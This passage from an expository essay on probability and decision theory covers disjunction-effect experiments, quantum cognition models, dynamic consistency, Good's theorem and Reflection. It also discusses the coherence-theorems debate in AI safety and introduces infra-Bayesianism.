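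The other experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had students play a series of these games, supposedly against a different student each time. Players defected on 97 per cent of trials when they knew that the opponent had defected, on 84 per cent when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and on 63 per cent when they didn't know.

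Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020) report in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* that later researchers have had difficulty replicating the gamble result. Kühberger and colleagues (2001) did not find the effect, and Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) did not find it for the gamble in a very close replication, part of a study with 890 people. Ziano and colleagues also randomly assigned people to answer either one version of a question or all of them. The design could matter, because someone who has just said that she would gamble after a win and after a loss has had her preferences pointed out to her. Broekaert and colleagues ran the gamble again online and studied this carry-over from one question to the next.

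The failed replications weaken the evidence that people violate the sure-thing principle. Even if every replication had succeeded, we would still have to ask separately whether the original figures break the law of total probability.

### From choice rates to the law

Let G be "accepts the second gamble", W "won the first" and L "lost the first". Many quantum modellers use 0.69 as P(G given W) and 0.57 as P(G given L). The law then requires P(G) to lie between them, but the rate for people who didn't know the outcome was 0.38. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning requires a defection rate between 84 and 97 per cent, but the observed rate was 63 per cent. Cheon and Takahashi (2011), in *Quantum phenomenology of conjunction fallacy*, use the name "sure-thing principle" for the requirement that the rate under uncertainty lie between the other two.

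Quantum models close the gap by adding an interference term to the classical sum. If winning and losing are equally likely, the classical sum for the gamble is 0.63, so the term must be −0.25. This is possible because the term, limited in the same way as in the builder example, can range from about −0.37 to 0.37.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to fit. With equal weights, the classical sum is 0.905, and the interference term would have to be about −0.28. But because players who knew the opponent's move rarely cooperated, the term's magnitude can't exceed 2 × √(0.015 × 0.08), or about 0.07. The simple formula therefore can't bring the defection rate below about 84 per cent.

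Cheon and Takahashi use a more flexible formula. They let the interference terms for the two choices vary separately, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With equal weights, one fit to the data cancels nearly all the probability, leaving 0.050 for defecting and 0.029 for cooperating, which rescale to 0.63 and 0.37. In an earlier study of sure-thing violations, Cheon and Takahashi found values close to the greatest possible cancellation. A fit that discards more than nine-tenths of the probability and rescales the rest does not convincingly explain why players cooperate.

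### Telling someone is not the same as conditioning

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, object to treating the three rates as if they came from one probability distribution, a step that comes before any of this fitting. Conditioning on W, the event that the first gamble was won, means considering only the cases where that happened, whether or not anyone tells the participant. Telling her is an intervention that can change how likely she is to accept the second gamble. The three rates therefore come from two distributions, one for an experiment that reveals the outcome and one for an experiment that doesn't.

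The law holds in both:

| | P(G given W) | P(G given L) | P(G) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome revealed | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Outcome not revealed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the bottom row, the conditional probabilities are equal because a participant's choice can't depend on an outcome she doesn't know. The usual argument combines P(G) from the bottom row with the conditional probabilities from the top row. The probability axioms apply to each distribution separately, so they don't determine how the two rows should be related.

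One could still suspect that sensible people would choose in such a way that the 0.38 had to lie between 0.57 and 0.69. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens show that this is wrong with an invented population, where 1 means that a person accepts the second gamble and 0 that she declines:

| | After a win | After a loss | Outcome unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the people | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The other half | 0 | 1 | 0 |
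| Share who accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Nobody here violates the sure-thing principle, because nobody would accept in both of the known cases. They could all be maximising expected utility. Suppose that for people in the top row, gambling again is worth 1 more than stopping after a win, and 2 less after a loss. If they don't know the outcome, gambling is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 compared with stopping, so they decline. For the other half, gambling is worth 2 less after a win and 1 more after a loss, so they decline too. Yet the acceptance rate when the outcome is unknown is far below the rates after a known win and after a known loss.

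A different population shows that the law can hold while everyone violates the principle:

| | After a win | After a loss | Outcome unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the people | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other half | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share who accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rates are equal, so they satisfy even the mistaken version of the law. The rates in these experiments therefore don't reliably show whether people follow or violate the sure-thing principle, and the principle doesn't follow from the law.

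The argument seems decisive for experiments of this kind. Counts of choices within a single group cannot break the law, because the number of people who accept equals the number who won and accept plus the number who lost and accept. An apparent violation can arise only from comparing groups that the experimenter has treated differently.

### The disjunction law

The population rates can still reveal violations of the sure-thing principle if they are extreme enough. Suppose 90 per cent of people would accept after a win and 80 per cent after a loss. At most 10 + 20 = 30 per cent would decline in at least one case, so at least 70 per cent would accept in both. If everyone obeys the principle, these people must also accept when they don't know the outcome.

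In general, let x_A and x_notA be the shares who would take an action if they knew that A had happened or that it hadn't, and x_U the share who would take it without knowing. The share who would take it in both known cases is at least x_A + x_notA − 1, which gives a lower limit on x_U. The same reasoning about people who would refuse in both cases gives an upper limit. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the result the disjunction law:

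x_A + x_notA − 1 ≤ x_U ≤ x_A + x_notA.

They also prove that no stricter test is possible using the three rates alone. Any rates that satisfy the disjunction law could come from a population in which everyone obeys the sure-thing principle.

The upper limit isn't a constraint in any of the 1992 data, since it is always above 1. The lower limit gives the following results, including the holiday experiment with students who had passed or failed an exam:

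| Experiment | Known cases | Lowest rate allowed | Observed when unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble | 69% and 57% | 26% | 38% |
| Holiday | 54% and 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 97% and 84% | 81% | 63% |

The three acceptance rates in the gamble could arise without anyone violating the principle. For example, 38 per cent of people might always accept, 31 per cent accept only if they know they won, 19 per cent accept only if they know they lost, and 12 per cent never accept. The evidence of violations in the gamble therefore comes entirely from the 98 people who answered every version. Some of the 30 violations there may be careless answers, because a single slip can make someone look inconsistent.

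Random slips that are equally common in all three conditions can't explain the Prisoner's Dilemma result, because they would pull every rate towards 50 per cent and make the disjunction law easier to satisfy. If the three rates came from the same people choosing once in each condition, at least 81 − 63 = 18 per cent of them would have defected in both known cases and cooperated in the unknown one.

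But the rates are shares of trials, and each participant played several games, so a few players could account for many of the inconsistent choices. We therefore can't conclude that 18 per cent of people violate the principle. Trials by the same player also aren't independent, which makes the rates less certain than if each trial came from a different player. The comparison also assumes that the mix of players and games was the same in each condition and that players didn't change their approach during the experiment. A player who learned to defect partway through could look inconsistent without violating the principle at any one time. To settle this, one would need to compare each player's three choices in the same game.

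A gap of 18 points is still large, and I would be surprised if these complications explained all of it.

More likely, some players violated the sure-thing principle, or it didn't apply to them because they treated their own choice as evidence about their opponent's. Neither would violate the law of total probability.

The result is also a problem for the simple quantum model, which has to obey the same lower limit. Let w be the weight on the opponent defecting. Even with the most favourable interference, the probability of cooperating when the move is unknown is at most

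(√(0.03w) + √(0.16(1 − w)))².

This is at most 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, because it falls short of 0.19 by the square of √(0.03(1 − w)) − √(0.16w). So the model can't produce a defection rate below 81 per cent, whatever the weights.

### A classical model that fits any three rates

Defenders of the original argument can say that by W or "the opponent defected" they meant what the player expects, not a fact about the world. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, find a hidden assumption in this reading. If the 97 per cent rate describes everyone who expects defection, and the 84 per cent rate everyone who expects cooperation, then expecting a move has the same effect as knowing it. If these two groups also form a partition, every player is certain of the opponent's move before anyone reveals it.

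Nasu and Maruyama drop this assumption. They assign each player a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly she expects the opponent to defect, and use it to divide players into three groups. Those near 0 behave like players who know the opponent cooperated, and those near 1 like players who know the opponent defected. Those in between are unsure and can defect at some other rate.

Suppose 10 per cent of players are in each of the extreme groups and 80 per cent are unsure. To get an overall rate of 63 per cent, the unsure players must defect about 56 per cent of the time:

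0.1 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.561 + 0.1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.63.

This is the law of total probability with three cases. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. They make the extreme groups small enough, then solve for the rate in the middle group.

So their model can match every such set of rates that the quantum model produces. It can also match the Prisoner's Dilemma rates, which the simple quantum model can't. But a model that can fit any three rates doesn't predict any of them. The 56 per cent is the value needed to make the sum come out right, and the experiments didn't measure it. The model also doesn't explain the original puzzle of why unsure players defect so much less than players who are certain either way. It shows that classical probability is compatible with the data, which is all Nasu and Maruyama claim about the three rates.

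An experimenter could test the model by measuring how strongly each player expects defection and then checking how often the unsure ones defect. But asking players what they expect might change what they do.

### Asking for a guess

Rachel Croson in 1999 and Jakub Tesař in 2020 asked players to guess the opponent's move instead of revealing it. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens say that their own argument doesn't cover such studies. Learning the opponent's move gives a player new information, which can justify a different choice, but merely guessing it does not.

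Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, discuss a similar experiment with pictures of faces. Participants decided whether to attack or withdraw, and some first had to say whether the face belonged to a "good guy" or a "bad guy". Those who categorised the faces chose "good guy" 17 per cent of the time. They attacked in about 41 per cent of the "good guy" cases and about 63 per cent of the "bad guy" cases, so their overall rate of attack was 59 per cent, as the law requires. Participants who didn't categorise the faces attacked 69 per cent of the time, more than either conditional rate.

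If participants had already categorised each face and the question only made them report the category, the two overall rates should have been equal. Unlike the gamble, this experiment therefore counts against that simple classical model. It doesn't count against the law itself, because only one group was asked the question. In a classical model, categorising a face can change the participant's state of mind, for example by making her more cautious.

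The quantum model can match these figures with an interference term of 0.10. But Tull and Ozawa mention another set of faces from the same research for which no value of the interference term works. The model can therefore be tested, which counts in its favor as a scientific hypothesis, but these data apparently refute it.

### The order of questions

Experiments that ask two questions in a row give more information than three choice rates do. In a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, 49 per cent of people answered yes to both questions when the questions came in one order, and 56 per cent when they came in the other. If people were just reporting fixed opinions, the order wouldn't matter.

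Order effects arise naturally in quantum models, because answering a question turns the arrow that represents the person's state. They can also arise in a simple classical model. Suppose a person's state is either "yes" or "no", and she answers each question by reporting it. Her state stays the same after she answers question A but reverses after she answers question B. If she starts at "yes", she answers yes to both questions when A comes first, but yes to B and no to A when B comes first. Tull and Ozawa prove that classical models in which answering can change the person's state can reproduce essentially any data from questions asked in sequence.

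Quantum models do make one sharp prediction about order, known as the QQ equality (for "quantum question"). The chance that someone gives the same answer to both questions shouldn't depend on which comes first:

P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A).

In two dimensions, a yes to A leaves the arrow along the line for A, so the chance of a yes to B depends only on the angle between the lines for A and B. A no to A leaves the arrow along the line for not-A, which makes the same angle with the line for not-B. That angle therefore determines the chance of giving the same answer to both questions, whichever question comes first and wherever the arrow started.

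Many polls satisfy the equality, which some researchers took as a sign that human judgement is quantum in form. Tull and Ozawa point out that fixed opinions satisfy it too, because they produce no order effects. The equality is a more informative test when order effects are present. The classical person whose state reverses fails it badly, since she always gives matching answers if A comes first and never does if B comes first. Other classical models pass, though classical probability doesn't require it, whereas the standard quantum model always passes. So polls that show order effects and satisfy the equality give the quantum model some support, while a reliable violation would refute its standard form.

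Asking A, then B, then A again is a harder test for the standard quantum model. People often repeat their first answer to A, especially if little time has passed. In the model, a question that produces order effects can also disturb the earlier answer, so the model can't account for both order effects and reliable repetition. A classical model can explain the repetition by assuming that people remember what they said. Quantum modellers have responded with more general kinds of measurement, but these give up some of the simplicity that made the original model attractive.

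Tull and Ozawa recommend that anyone who wants to rule out classical models more generally look at pairs of decisions that people make in parallel. If each decision depends on a separate part of the person's mental state, and neither affects the other, classical correlations between them must obey Bell's inequalities. Data that violated these inequalities would rule out every classical model of this kind. But that conclusion would be only as strong as the assumption that the two decisions don't influence each other, which is much harder to guarantee within one mind than between two distant particles.

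### Judged probabilities

Participants in these experiments do not report their credences. Research on the conjunction fallacy comes closer to eliciting them. Participants read that Linda is bright, majored in philosophy and cares about discrimination and social justice, and then judge how likely various descriptions of her are. In data that Cheon and Takahashi analyse, the average rating was 0.241 for "bank teller" and 0.401 for "feminist bank teller".

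By the law of total probability, Linda's chance of being a bank teller is her chance of being a feminist bank teller plus her chance of being a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The average ratings were 0.241 for bank teller and 0.401 for feminist bank teller, so the chance that she is a bank teller who isn't a feminist would have to be 0.241 − 0.401 = −0.16, and a probability can't be negative. Averaging can't explain this, because the average of coherent sets of credences is itself coherent. If the same people gave both ratings, and the ratings express their credences, at least one of those people must have incoherent credences.

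Both conditions are open to doubt. People may have rated how well each description fits Linda rather than its probability, or taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. If the ratings do mean what they appear to, they violate the law of total probability in the strict sense. The results from the gamble and the Prisoner's Dilemma would not violate it even if every participant had answered with perfect care.

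Cheon and Takahashi fit their formula to two of these pairs of ratings and find that it describes the remaining twelve fairly well. They have to assume a value for the chance that Linda is a feminist, because the experiment didn't measure it. One of the two interference settings also differs greatly from the one they found for sure-thing violations. Even a perfect fit would describe how people arrive at their ratings without making the ratings coherent. Someone who pays 0.4 for a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller and sells a bet that she is a bank teller for 0.25 is certain to lose at least 0.15.

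## What agents lose over a sequence of choices

Someone who bets according to the ratings for Linda can lose money on trades made all at once. Agents who use the maxmin rule, like Buchak's agent who squares probabilities, never accept a set of simultaneous bets that guarantees a loss. Defenders of the classical theory therefore ask what happens when such agents choose more than once and learn something in between. In this section, coherence means never making a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent with less than another available plan would have.

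By this standard, agents who depart from the classical theory can lose over time. Whether they do depends as much on how they make successive choices as on their credences.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after learning something, she still wants to carry out the plan she judged best beforehand. Odysseus was not. Before he sailed past the sirens, he wanted to hear their song and stay on his ship, but he knew that the song would make him want to jump into the sea. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, use his story to explain two ways of choosing, and philosophers also discuss a third:

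- A myopic chooser acts on his present preferences and ignores what he will want later. A myopic Odysseus would rather not be tied up, so he sails past untied and drowns.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and takes them as given. A sophisticated Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast.
- A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it, even if he would no longer choose it afresh. A resolute Odysseus sails past untied and stays aboard. This is the best result of the three, if the song leaves him able to do it.

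An agent who uses the maxmin rule judges each option by its lowest expected value across her range of credences. Suppose she knows that a coin is fair, so she values a unit bet on heads at 0.5. She will then learn whether "the coin landed heads if and only if A" is true, where A is the claim from the dilation example that she knows nothing about. Either answer will dilate her credence in heads to the whole range from 0 to 1, so she will value the bet at 0.

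Suppose she can buy the bet for 0.3 before she hears the answer, and a dealer will offer her 0.01 for it afterwards. She can also pay 0.1 not to hear the answer.

| Way of choosing | What she does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Buys the bet, hears the answer, sells the bet | Certain loss of 0.29 |
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee, buys the bet, keeps it | Expected gain of 0.1 |
| Resolute | Buys the bet, hears the answer, keeps the bet | Expected gain of 0.2 |

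The sophisticated agent knows that she would sell the bet for 0.01 after either answer, so she will pay any fee below 0.2 to avoid hearing the answer. She may still win money, but she is certain to end up 0.1 poorer than if she had heard the answer for free and kept the bet.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if a classical agent can learn something for free before she chooses, her expected utility from learning first is at least as high as from choosing now. She therefore has no reason to pay to avoid the information.

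Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from, and you can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If you choose without knowing the urn, you should bet, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If you find out the urn first, you will bet on X and decline on Y, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Knowing the urn also helps when it is a less reliable guide to the marble's colour. If X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y the reverse, the bet is worth 2.2 on X and −0.2 on Y, so finding out first gives an expected gain of 1.1, compared with 1 if you don't.

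To see why the theorem holds, imagine a table with a row for each act and a column for each thing you might learn. Each entry, V(act, E), is the expected utility of that act if you learn E. By the same averaging as in the law of total probability, the value of an act now is the average of its row, weighted by your credence in each E. If you choose now, you get the best row average. If you learn first, you can pick the best entry in each column, so

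Σ P(E) × max V(act, E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × V(act, E).

The left side sums the best entry in each column, and the right side is the total of the best single row. Learning is strictly better if no single act is best in every column you think possible.

The maxmin agent gets the opposite result because she takes minimums where Good's agent takes maximums. Whichever answer she gets, she then uses a function that gives heads a credence of 0, although no single function in her set would do so for both answers.

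Good's theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has the same options and cares about their outcomes in the same way whether or not she learns. Learning who committed the murder in a novel you are about to read isn't free in this sense, because it spoils the book. A medical test isn't free if your insurer will see the result and raise your premium. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" if stated without such conditions.

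The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the agent must also be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the best act. He imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of the experiment's result. He also imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. A classical agent who expects either problem may be wise to pay to avoid learning the result, so paying to avoid it doesn't prove that an agent's credences are non-classical.

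An agent's attitude to risk can even lead her to pay to avoid information. In the Allais choices, Buchak's agent preferred a certain million to option 2, which pays nothing on number 1, 5 million on numbers 2 to 11 and 1 million on the rest. Suppose she will learn whether the number is 11 or lower before she chooses. If it is, her chance of 5 million under option 2 rises to 10/11, and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24, compared with 1 for a certain million, so she will take it. If the number is higher, she gets a million either way. Learning first therefore leaves her with option 2, which she likes less than a certain million, so she would pay to choose the million now.

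Bradley and Steele show that any sophisticated agent will also sometimes pay to avoid information if mixing two gambles with the same third gamble reverses its preference between them. The independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's P2, forbids such reversals. So an agent with classical credences can still pay to avoid information if it violates the sure-thing principle.

### Whether paying for ignorance is a fault

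The sophisticated agent who pays 0.1 chooses sensibly given what she would do later, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. But the sirens change what Odysseus wants, whereas the maxmin agent's goals stay the same and she learns only something true. She pays to avoid a choice that her own decision rule would later lead her to make. This is a fault in the rule, or at least in applying it afresh each time she learns something.

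Bradley and Steele agree that the decision rule causes the problem, and they defend a more permissive rule for sets of probabilities. Under this rule, an agent may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value under every probability function in her set. They prove that with it, listening to free evidence is always permissible.

They explain this by comparing the set to a committee with one member for each function. A member who is certain of A would like the committee to hear the answer. If the answer is "true", the coin landed heads and she would keep the bet, which is worth 1. If it is "false", she would sell the bet for 0.01. She expects an average of 0.505 from hearing the answer, compared with 0.5 from keeping the bet without hearing it. By Good's theorem, every member thinks hearing would be at least as good as not hearing if she controlled the later choice. No member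 controls that choice, so none can be sure that hearing is better. None can rule it out either, so the committee may listen.

The permissive rule also allows the committee to pay not to hear the evidence, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets can avoid this. They therefore give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational and ask only that an agent never be *required* to avoid it. This result is weaker than Good's, because the rule still permits an agent to take a sure loss of 0.1.

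Another response is to change the set or the way she updates it. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, notes that maxmin agents generally find it hard to be dynamically consistent while also ignoring the past, which means choosing only on the basis of what can still happen. He describes two remedies:

- Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider require the set to be "rectangular", which means that the agent can combine any credences she might have after one answer with any she might have after the other. In the coin example, the set must then include a function that gives heads a credence of 0 after both answers. By the law of total probability, this function also gives heads 0 today. The agent is now consistent, but she won't pay anything for a bet on a coin she knows to be fair.
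- Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the update depend on the agent's earlier choices and options. After hearing the answer, she could drop the functions that would make her sell. (Infra-Bayesianism also makes its update depend on what would have happened if the news had been different.)

In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2022) study agents who prefer one option to another only if it is better according to every function in their set. They prove that no rule for updating sets by Bayes' law guarantees both dynamic consistency and freedom from dilation for every set, so an agent who wants both must restrict the sets she starts with.

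A resolute agent can keep her set and her usual way of updating, but after hearing the answer she has to turn down 0.01 for a bet that she now values at 0. A critic will ask why an earlier plan should count against her present judgement. Her best reply is that she would have wanted to sell the bet, whichever answer she heard. Selling would therefore be part of a policy that was certain to lose 0.29, and she knew this when she planned to keep the bet.

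Her reply works only for offers she foresaw. If the dealer turns up unexpectedly, she must work out what she would have planned if she had known he was coming. This takes more memory and computation than judging each offer by itself.

### Reflection and tomorrow's credences

Reflection is the principle that an agent's credence today should equal her expectation of her credence tomorrow. If she is certain to conditionalize on whichever case of a partition she learns, Reflection is the law of total probability applied to her credences today and tomorrow. If the builder will hear tomorrow whether her steel is coming, Reflection requires the same 0.7 today as before.

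If her credence today is 0.6 instead, the bookmaker can use his earlier Dutch book without the called-off bets. He makes the other two deals today, waits for the news, and then sells her an ordinary bet on A for 0.8 or 0.6. She again loses 0.1 either way.

An agent can break Reflection without being irrational if she expects to lose information. Suppose the builder is certain today that her steel arrived on a Tuesday, but expects that in a year she will have forgotten the day and her credence in Tuesday will be 0.2. She has no reason to lower her credence to 0.2 now. A bookmaker could sell her a unit bet on Tuesday for 0.99 today and buy it back for 0.21 next year, but this loss results from her forgetting and doesn't show that her credences today are wrong. She could avoid it by leaving herself a note, or by resolving never to sell.

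Agents who are unsure of their own credences are a harder case. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but whose credence will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although her credence today is 0.5. If the coin lands tails and she doesn't know that she is still unsure, she can't use her uncertainty to infer tails.

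Zollman and Dorst compare her with a second agent whose credences follow the same pattern but who always knows what they are. If the coin lands tails, this second agent starts to take seriously the possibility that it landed heads without her noticing, which she had ruled out the day before. Zollman and Dorst call the second agent incoherent because a bookmaker can exploit her under all three sets of betting rules they consider.

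The agent who doesn't know her own credences is better protected. Suppose she has to post her credences as prices. If she sees that she has posted 0.5 for heads, she can infer that the coin landed tails and correct herself. If she doesn't, the bookmaker can exploit her, unless he has to fix all his offers in advance. This all assumes she knows that her actions reliably match her credences. If they match only roughly, she learns less from watching herself, and her violations of Reflection can last. Zollman and Dorst leave open whether she is then irrational, because it isn't clear what a fair Dutch book would be for such an agent.

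Reflection is also difficult to state for sets of probabilities, since a literal version conflicts with dilation. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) proposes two alternative principles about when to treat someone as an expert, and shows that an agent with a set of probabilities treats her better-informed self as one. A classical agent who does this will never pay to avoid free evidence, but an agent with a set of probabilities may be allowed to.

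### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some AI safety researchers use these ideas to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They cite "coherence theorems", which they take to show that any agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that a capable system will look like an expected-utility maximiser, because it would avoid such strategies. Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made it well known.

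The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023. Writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he went through the theorems that people cite and argued that none of them has this conclusion:

| Result | What it constrains | Connection to avoidable losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences, with probabilities given | None |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences, from which it derives probabilities | None |
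| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief | None |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences and how they change | Yes |
| Complete class theorem | Policies for acting on observations | Yes, if preferences are complete and transitive |

Completeness is the part of Savage's P1 that requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you are undecided, and still undecided when a dollar is added to the egg, you have what he calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent your preferences.

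A gap in your preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose you can keep the egg or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you might give up the egg. You also have no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so you might then take the egg minus a dollar, which leaves you a dollar worse off than if you had kept the egg.

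But your preferences don't force you to do this. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg, you would take the album. He proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. She would give up the egg only if some later option was no worse than it. Any option the policy then forbids is worse than the egg, so by transitivity it can't be better than that later option.

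John Wentworth suggested that an agent trade only for something she strictly prefers. This policy prevents the loss of a dollar, but an agent who follows it will never swap the egg for the album, even if she could then swap the album for the egg and an extra dollar.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. This rules out Thornley's policy, under which choices depend on options the agent has already rejected. Thornley replies that, even if this is a rule of rationality, an advanced AI system might not follow it. The original argument was a prediction about such systems, and they could avoid losses by following the policy.

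Several critics thought Thornley was arguing about the meaning of "coherence theorem". They counted any theorem that derives a property of agents from reasonable principles as a coherence theorem, and they said few people had claimed that such theorems settle how every advanced system will behave. Thornley answered that the first premise of the argument is false whatever we call the theorems.

Other critics objected that an agent who follows his policy has to foresee offers and remember what she has turned down, and that the policy gradually completes her preferences. For example, once she has given up the egg for the album, she acts as if the album were better than the egg with a dollar less. After she has made enough choices, an observer might find a utility function that fits most of what she does. This is a better reason than the theorems to expect capable agents to resemble expected-utility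 maximisers, but it is not a proof, because an agent can have many gaps in her preferences and her earlier choices may determine how she fills them.

This dispute is mostly about preferences and has little bearing on credences. Someone can have exact classical credences about everything and still have no preference between the egg and the album. If an agent has a single price for every bet, the Dutch book theorems constrain her credences even if her other preferences are incomplete.

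However, having a single price for every bet is a form of completeness, and agents with sets of probabilities may lack it. Suppose the buyer of the coin bet prefers one option to another only if every probability function in her set agrees. Beissner and Zierhut prove that, for preferences of this kind, updating every function separately is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency. After she hears the answer, she has no preference between keeping the bet and selling it for 0.01. Selling would leave her with a loss of 0.29, which is worse than never buying the bet, an option she turned down. Under Thornley's policy, she therefore keeps the bet. Unlike the maxmin agent, she can do this without overriding a preference for selling.

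## Infra-Bayesianism as a theory of agents without a single prior

The maxmin agent who sold her coin bet for 0.01 went wrong because she updated every function in her set separately and then judged the dealer's offer afresh. Infra-Bayesianism keeps the set and the maxmin rule but changes the update. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing the theory in 2020, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The theory is the most developed attempt to build a theory of learning agents on imprecise probability. In this section, coherence means dynamic consistency.

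### An agent smaller than its world

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible environments. If the true environment is among them, theorems guarantee, under suitable conditions, that the agent will come to act about as well as if it had known the true environment from the start. An agent that is part of the world can rarely rely on this. The world contains the agent, and perhaps others at least as complex, so a full description of it takes more computation than the agent has. Even AIXI has this problem. It considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

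Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a similar difficulty for two players in a game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But the strategy that does well against every member of the class may lie outside it, and a player who adopts that strategy makes the other's assumption false.

An agent whose hypotheses are all false can still update, but the result may be a poor guide to action. Suppose the builder considers only two hypotheses, that her supplier delivers on any given day with probability 0.9 or that it does so with probability 0.1. In fact, it delivers on every even-numbered day and on about half of the odd-numbered days, in a pattern too complicated for her to work out. Deliveries come on about three days in four, so her credence in the first hypothesis approaches 1. She then expects a delivery on each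 odd-numbered day with a credence of about 0.9, and she will be wrong on about half of those days however long she watches.

She would do better with the hypothesis "a delivery comes on every even-numbered day", which is true and simple and places no constraint on the other days. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and act with hypotheses of this kind.

### Choosing a policy for the worst case

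An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments. The builder's new hypothesis contains every environment in which deliveries come on even-numbered days, whatever happens on the odd ones. She assigns no probabilities to the environments in the set, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty.

A policy is a plan for what to do after each possible series of observations. The agent applies the maxmin rule to whole policies, treating each environment in the set as a possible case. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever selects the worst environment "Murphy", but the world need not be hostile. In a more favorable environment, the agent gets more than it was guaranteed.

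An agent can also have several hypotheses and give them ordinary prior weights. It then averages their worst-case values.

### Why updating each environment separately fails

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the problem with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and has no probabilities for them. Before the toss, its four plans have these expected rewards:

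| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads and the agent conditionalizes each environment on this. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

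An agent that can randomise faces a sharper conflict. Its best plan is to say "tails" three-quarters of the time after heads and always after tails, which guarantees 0.625. After separate updating, it would rather say "tails" half the time.

The agent has forgotten what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. Under its plan, the tails branch was worth 0.5 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so REVERSE HEADS was the environment where it most needed a good result after heads.

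### The update rule

Infra-Bayesianism records these amounts. Each member of the agent's set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability function over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. The pair assigns a reward function f the value λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the expected value of f under μ. An ordinary probability function has λ = 1 and b = 0. The set is called an infradistribution, and its value for f is the lowest that any member assigns.

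Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

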